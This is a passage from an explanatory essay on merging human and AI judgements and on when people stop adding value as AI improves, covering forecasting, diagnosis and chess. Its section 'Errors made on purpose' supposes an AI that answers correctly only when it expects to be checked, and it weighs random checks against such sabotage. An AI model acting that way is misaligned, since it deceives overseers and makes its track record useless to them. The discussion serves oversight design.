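log-odds of the first option = *b*₀ + *b*ₕ*x*ₕ + *b*ₐ*x*ₐ.

Here *x*ₕ is the human's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second, and *x*ₐ is the same for the AI. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the three *b* values from past cases. The formula would be the log-odds rule for even prior odds if the confidences were log-odds, *b*₀ were 0 and the other two *b* values were 1. Learned weights can instead discount a party that is overconfident or mostly repeats what the other knows.

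The test used 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each made up of a real abstract and a copy in which GPT-4 had changed the results. Three versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 171 neuroscientists judged which abstract was real, and the neuroscientists rated their confidence. Each model chose the abstract whose wording was more predictable to it, and the size of the difference in predictability served as its confidence. The researchers always tested the formula on a pair they had left out when fitting it.

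The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a neuroscientist's judgement improved on the accuracy of every model and every group of models, including all three together. The combined judgement was therefore more accurate than both the best individual judge and the best group of models. A neuroscientist paired with a model was also more accurate than two models.

This advantage depended on confidence. When Yáñez and colleagues gave every answer the same confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams of models. But on the most distorted pictures in the 2022 image study, removing confidence did not hurt human-classifier teams. The classifiers gave high probabilities to most of their answers, so their confidence added little information.

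They deliberately chose abstracts on which people and models were close in accuracy, and did not use the best models available. They expect the benefit of adding people to shrink as models improve, because people can't improve on a model that is never wrong.

### When merging adds little

Each of these formulas was fitted to cases with known answers. Byun and Wilder proposed a formula for someone unsure of the AI's quality. It first removes the part of the AI's estimate that is predictable from the human's, then adds a fraction of the remainder to the human's estimate. The fraction is chosen to help even if the AI is as poor as the person thinks possible.

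The guaranteed gain from combining two judgements shrinks quickly as their errors overlap. The formula guarantees a gain only when the error covariance is below a certain limit, and the gain is proportional to the square of the distance below that limit. If the limit is 0.2, a covariance of 0.1 cuts the guaranteed gain by three quarters compared with no covariance.

They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 models on 7,383 human forecasts and on predictions for 43 social-science experiments. The table shows the mean squared error with ordinary prompts.

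| | Forecasts | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| AI | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| Human after recalibration | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Merged estimate | 0.154 | 0.00510 |

The merged estimates were better than either the human's or the AI's original estimates, but almost all of the improvement came from recalibrating the human's. On the forecasts, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, so the AI's estimates added almost no information. On the experiments, asking the AI for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation to −0.34, and the merged error fell to 0.00490, about 6% below the recalibrated human's. Byun and Wilder recalibrated only the human's estimates, so a recalibrated AI might have done as well as the merged estimates. They also did not compare the results with those of a group of AIs.

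Merging can even reduce accuracy if the AI is much better than the human and the formula ignores this. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had language models, managers and investors rank 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.45 for the best investor. Merging their rankings gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Merging Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, gave 0.77, though this gain could be due to chance. A formula with learned weights might have given the investor less influence, but learning those weights requires past predictions with known outcomes.

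### Objections to using a formula

*People may not accept the result.* Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people who have seen a formula make errors may reject it. A doctor may also be unwilling to sign a calculated diagnosis that she would not have made herself. If she can overrule the formula, the arrangement becomes AI assistance, and the outcome again depends on how well she judges the advice.

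One design avoids this by having a second person decide only when the first person and the AI, judging separately, disagree. In effect, this is a majority vote of two people and an AI. Every final answer has at least one person's endorsement, so someone can take responsibility for it.

In the running example, if their errors are independent, the human and the AI are both right on 53.25% of cases and disagree on 39.5%. A second person who is also right 71% of the time, independently of both, would settle 71% of those disagreements correctly, adding 28 percentage points. Total accuracy would be 81.3%, slightly more than the 80.5% from following the higher recalibrated confidence, and nobody would need to state a confidence. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual figure would probably be lower.

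*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with ordinary AI advice on ten existing data sets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The researchers simulated the design by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The design was more accurate than AI advice on all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

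| When the human and the AI disagreed | With AI advice | With a second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer was the AI's | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer was the human's | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The second person sided with the AI much more often, which helped overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases. The extra accuracy required a second person on 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. A hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for these cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found that the design was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of people alone on six data sets and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements.

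*The person must answer before seeing the AI's answer.* Otherwise the formula may count the AI's opinion twice, once directly and once through the person. This is hard to arrange when the AI's output appears as soon as a doctor opens a scan. The AI must also answer without seeing the person's answer. In the doctor-first version of the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctor's answer seems to have influenced the AI's. A program that applies a fixed formula to two answers, each given without seeing the other, avoids this problem.

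*Most formulas need past data on both parties.* Learning the weights requires a record of both parties' judgements on the same cases. Many physicians in the diagnosis study had judged too few cases to have a weight of their own, so they all shared one, which gave an excellent physician's judgement no more influence than a poor physician's.

The method that Nalisnick and colleagues tested treats the human's answer as independent evidence and can work with two separate sets of records. One set is used to train the AI, and the other shows how often people give each answer for each true answer. But the table of human answers grows quickly, from 4 entries for a yes/no question to 256 for the 16 image categories. The method also generally does not preserve the human's calibration.

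Equal weights are a reasonable choice when there are few past cases and the parties are similarly accurate. In the diagnosis study, groups with equal weights generally beat individual physicians and models, although learned weights usually did better. Asking a second person to settle disagreements needs no past data either, but it too can fail when one party is much more accurate. In one of the ten data sets, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right on 87% of reviews and people on 51%. If their errors were independent, letting a second person settle disagreements would give an accuracy of only about 70%.

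## How the answer changes as AI improves

As AI improves, it makes fewer errors for people to correct. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases, even a perfect human partner can raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

Real partners also make mistakes, and these matter more as the AI improves. Suppose a person overrules an AI on half of the yes/no cases it gets wrong. If the AI is wrong on 25% of cases, this raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and the person comes out ahead as long as they overrule fewer than 1 in 6 of its right answers. If the AI is wrong on 2% of cases, the gain is 1 point, and overruling just over 1 in 100 of its right answers cancels it.

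This arithmetic counts every error equally, although some errors do far more harm than others. We also can't use it to work out how good an AI must become before a person's help stops being useful, because that depends on what each of them knows and how the person uses the AI's advice.

### A model of assistance

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who has some information, sees an AI's estimate and then makes the final decision. They split the effect of seeing the estimate into two parts:

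benefit of assistance = value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it.

The first part is the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from the AI's estimate, given what the person already knows. The second is how far the person's decisions fall short of that ideal. If the shortfall is larger than the potential gain, the person does better without the AI.

An AI's own accuracy is a poor guide to the first part. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. A flag from only one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean 83%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, it takes both flags to justify it. At the other extreme, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing to what the expert knows, however accurate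 it is.

To study cases in between, the model treats evidence as many small, equally reliable clues. The person and the AI each have some of these clues and average them to form an estimate. A stronger AI has more clues. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the kind of work. If each new version of an AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the overlap stays about the same. It changes if the AI gets a new kind of data, such as video of the patient.

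The person in the model makes one mistake, correlation neglect. They know how reliable each estimate is but treat the two as independent, so they count the shared clues twice. Amin and colleagues base this assumption on experiments, including work by Enke and Zimmermann, who showed that people combining several sources systematically neglect the correlation between them. For example, suppose one analyst forecasts sales of 100. Two others each start with a figure of 20 but forecast 60, after averaging their own figure with the first analyst's. The average of the three forecasts is 73, while the average of the three original figures is 47. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seem to have made the same kind of mistake with an AI's predictions.

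### Low, middle and high overlap

Let *B* be the strength of the background knowledge that everyone shares, *H* the strength of the human's evidence and *A* the strength of the AI's. (Strength here is one divided by the variance of the error.) If *λ* is the overlap and *T* = *B* + *H* + *A*, the expected squared errors are:

- human alone: 1/(*B* + *H*)
- AI alone: 1/(*B* + *A*)
- human with AI: 1/*T* + 2*λA*/*T*²

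The last term is the penalty for overlap. The table applies these formulas with *B* and *H* both set to 1, so *A* is the AI's evidence as a multiple of the human's. Lower figures are better.

| *A* | Human alone | AI alone | Together, 25% overlap | Together, 60% overlap | Together, 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.521 |
| 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.380 | 0.460 | 0.506 |
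| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.497 |

The best arrangement changes in a different order at each level of overlap.

With *low overlap* (below 50%), even a weak AI helps, and assistance stays best until the AI is much stronger than the human. At 25% overlap, the AI does better alone once it has about 2.6 times the human's evidence.

With *middle overlap*, a weak AI makes the person worse, because the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new clues. At 60% overlap, the AI starts to help when it has 0.4 times the human's evidence, and it does better alone when it has more than about 1.2 times.

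With *high overlap*, assistance is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone until the AI has more evidence than they do, and the AI should decide alone after that. High overlap means above 75% in this example, and above 1/2 + *H*/(2(*B* + *H*)) in general.

### Why the AI eventually does better alone

All three sequences end with the AI deciding alone. As the AI gathers more clues, the person has less to add but still counts shared clues twice. At 60% overlap and *A* = 1.25, the two together have an error of 0.450, slightly worse than the 0.444 of the AI alone. If the person allowed correctly for the overlap, their combined error would be 0.423, which is better than the AI alone.

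Amin and colleagues show that a person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. The case for automation in their model therefore depends on the assumption that people never learn to use AI better. They conclude that training or better interfaces could keep people useful for longer, as could AI designed to predict what people miss. In the pooled experiments described earlier, teams lost most when the AI was better than the person, which fits the model, but most of those experiments gave people no feedback to learn from.

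The result also holds only if the AI's evidence keeps growing past the threshold. If most of the relevant clues come from examining a patient and the AI can't access them, it may run out of new clues before reaching the threshold.

The person in the model also knows exactly how reliable both parties are, so the thresholds don't directly apply to miscalibrated people. Overconfidence could increase the harm from misuse, but it could also reduce it, because a person who ignores a weak AI avoids counting its evidence twice.

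### Human-computer chess teams

Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, so chess offers a test of what happens after AI surpasses people. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. An improved version beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Kasparov later promoted "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team, known as a centaur.

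People remained useful for about a decade after that defeat. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best programs in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Centaur players said they could tell where they had an advantage over their program, although it was the stronger player. This resembles the low-overlap sequence, in which the team stays ahead well after the AI has passed the human.

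In chess, the human's role changed as programs improved. According to Kasparov, as recounted in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the human at first handled strategy and the computer tactics, but later the human increasingly did "quality control", checking that the program's moves fitted a broader plan. Today's best programs, such as Stockfish, are far stronger than Deep Blue (Ciancarini and Pareschi, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, 2026). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that a human contribution can become neutral or harmful as the machine gets stronger.

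The freestyle results suggest that the human stopped helping no earlier than 2008, but the exact date is hard to determine. A centaur who plays every move the program recommends does as well as the program, so a human can stop contributing without any visible change in results. Ciancarini and Pareschi add that even if an engine improves a person's play, the pair may not be better than the engine alone.

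*Modeling the Centaur* also simulated such teams, pairing Leela, a strong chess program, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves. A chess expert could identify only a small part of the advantages each partner had over the other. So even when a weaker partner could help, people may not know when to rely on it.

The timing in chess may not apply elsewhere. The human has no private information because both players see the whole board, so automation should come sooner than in medicine. But chess players soon find out whether they won, which makes it easier to learn how to work with a program.

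### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a more recent test. The platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of its best human forecasters (Pros) competes against a team of the best AI systems (bots). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
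|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in each of the last two tournaments could easily be due to chance. Still, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in the spring.

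Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its human baseline is old. The Metaculus results also show a near tie, and they are better evidence on this point because their human forecasts are new and come from a team.

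Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI that relies on such prices needs people, or other AI systems, to keep them accurate.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. It is less clear how well this carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

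There is less evidence on mixtures of human and AI forecasts. The AI system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than market prices, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone. Adding a weaker forecaster's predictions to a stronger one's can improve the result if the two make different errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the others know. People might therefore improve the forecasts of an AI that is more accurate than they are. But when Csaszar and colleagues merged the best investor's rankings with the best model's, the result was worse than the model's rankings alone.

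*ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that top human forecasters use language models too, so the Pros' forecasts may already combine human and AI judgment. If so, the near tie is between people with AI and AI alone, as the model by Amin and colleagues predicts at the point where automation takes over. Metaculus reports that the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Because the two teams did well on different questions, a good way of combining their forecasts might have beaten both.

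### Information the AI cannot see

People may remain useful longest where they have information that the AI lacks. They can be much less accurate than the AI and still help. Suppose a much better AI in the rare-disease example flags 95% of patients with the disease and only 0.1% of those without it. A patient it flags has a 49% chance of having the disease. That chance rises to 98.5% if the doctor, who is no better than before, also flags the patient, and falls to 22% if she does not. Her opinion still determines whether treatment is worthwhile, provided her errors are independent of the AI's.

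However, people can often give the AI the missing information, as the tenant can with her landlord's email. They can then defer to the AI's new answer, supplying facts but not weighing them. Some information is harder to share because people can't put it into words or have promised to keep it private. But an AI can also find information that people have no time to look for. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, who works with the company that built the agent, now thinks people's practical sense of how things tend to go matters less in forecasting than he used to think.

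### Track records that expire

A record of an AI's accuracy may stop being useful when a new version appears. The Pros led the bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by 1.25 in the next comparison, in spring 2026. Someone who still relied on the 2025 results would have been too ready to overrule the newer bots.

Keeping the same model doesn't fully solve the problem, because its knowledge goes out of date. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* cites a benchmark on which models' performance on true/false news questions fell 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

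As AI improves, people also take longer to learn when to overrule it. Measuring how often a person catches an AI's errors requires a good number of those errors. An AI that is wrong on 25% of cases makes 100 errors in 400 cases on average. One that is wrong on 2% takes 5,000 cases to make 100 errors, and its developer may have replaced it by then.

A good remedy is to save old cases and run each new model on them. If a hospital has 1,000 past scans with known outcomes and doctors' independent readings, it can update the joint record just by running the new model on those scans. This works as long as the model wasn't trained on the outcomes. It works badly for public events, because a model trained on reports of what happened can't reliably ignore them. The doctors' readings can also go out of date if their skill has changed.

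### Rare disasters

A long record can still be too short to include a rare disaster. If none occurred in *n* independent cases, the true disaster rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. After 1,000 such cases, that limit is about 0.3%.

Suppose an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a disaster does 1,000. An AI makes ordinary errors on 2% of cases and a person on 5%, so following the AI seems to prevent 0.03 units of harm per case. But if following the AI also carried a 0.3% risk of disaster, that would add 3 units of harm per case, 100 times as much. It would take about 100,000 cases without a disaster to rule out a risk large enough to cancel the AI's advantage.

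One forecasting bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake over units. Among prize-winning bots in one tournament, those that limited how extreme their probabilities could be tended to score higher, probably because one mistake made with near certainty can wipe out a season of gains.

But a person's record has the same gap, so the gap in the AI's record is not automatically a reason to let the person decide. A doctor with 1,000 cases and no disaster may also have a 0.3% risk. One difference is that many hospitals may use the same AI, so one flaw could cause the same disaster in all of them, while doctors' rare mistakes are more varied.

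When an action is irreversible, requiring both the human and the AI to agree protects against disasters that only one of them would cause. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly suggests that laboratories could let an AI select routine experiments by itself but have people approve hazardous or irreversible ones. Requiring human approval for every experiment could slow the work without making it more reliable.

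### Errors made on purpose

The arguments so far treat an AI's errors as accidents. But an AI with its own aims might answer correctly when someone was likely to check and incorrectly when that served its aims. Its record on checked cases could then be excellent but no guide to the cases that matter most. Recalibration would not help, because it works only if answers at a given confidence are right as often in the future as in the past.

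People may also have trouble noticing such errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that passed the available tests, while remaining highly confident. The researchers arranged for these faults, so the study is not evidence that AI systems sabotage code on their own.

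Random checks can help if the AI can't tell which answers people will check. If people thoroughly check 5% of answers, an AI that gives 20 deliberately wrong ones has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 5% for an AI that gives only one. Random checks work better against repeated sabotage than against a single decisive act. To guard against a single act, it is safer to limit the effects any one answer can have. An independent human check can also catch some errors. In the oversight tasks described earlier, people were right and the AI wrong on about 13% of questions.

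People needn't distrust every answer just because an AI might give some wrong ones deliberately. A chatbot has no obvious reason to mislead a tenant about her lease, so its record on leases remains a reasonable guide. That record is much weaker evidence about its answers on its own safety, or on whether another AI has sabotaged some work.

### Loss of skill

Finally, using AI can make people less useful as a check on it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, 20% compared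 with 11%.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment, with 667 people, avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI became available. The gap was smaller, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. In a third experiment, AI assistance also hurt later performance in reading comprehension.

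How well people did seemed to depend on how they used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

These sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so the results may reflect lower effort after losing a convenient tool more than a lasting loss of skill. But some of the regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described longer-term effects. One said that their coding skills were "getting rusty", and another had stopped examining the AI's work closely after it did well.

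If a reliable AI is always available, losing a skill may do little harm, just as few people now suffer from being slow at long division. The loss matters more when the person's job is to correct the AI. In the independent version of the running example, the gain from asking the human about the AI's less confident answers would disappear if the human's accuracy on those cases fell from 71% to 60%.

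Regular practice without the AI could prevent some of this loss. People could get that practice from the random cases they answer independently to keep a joint record up to date.
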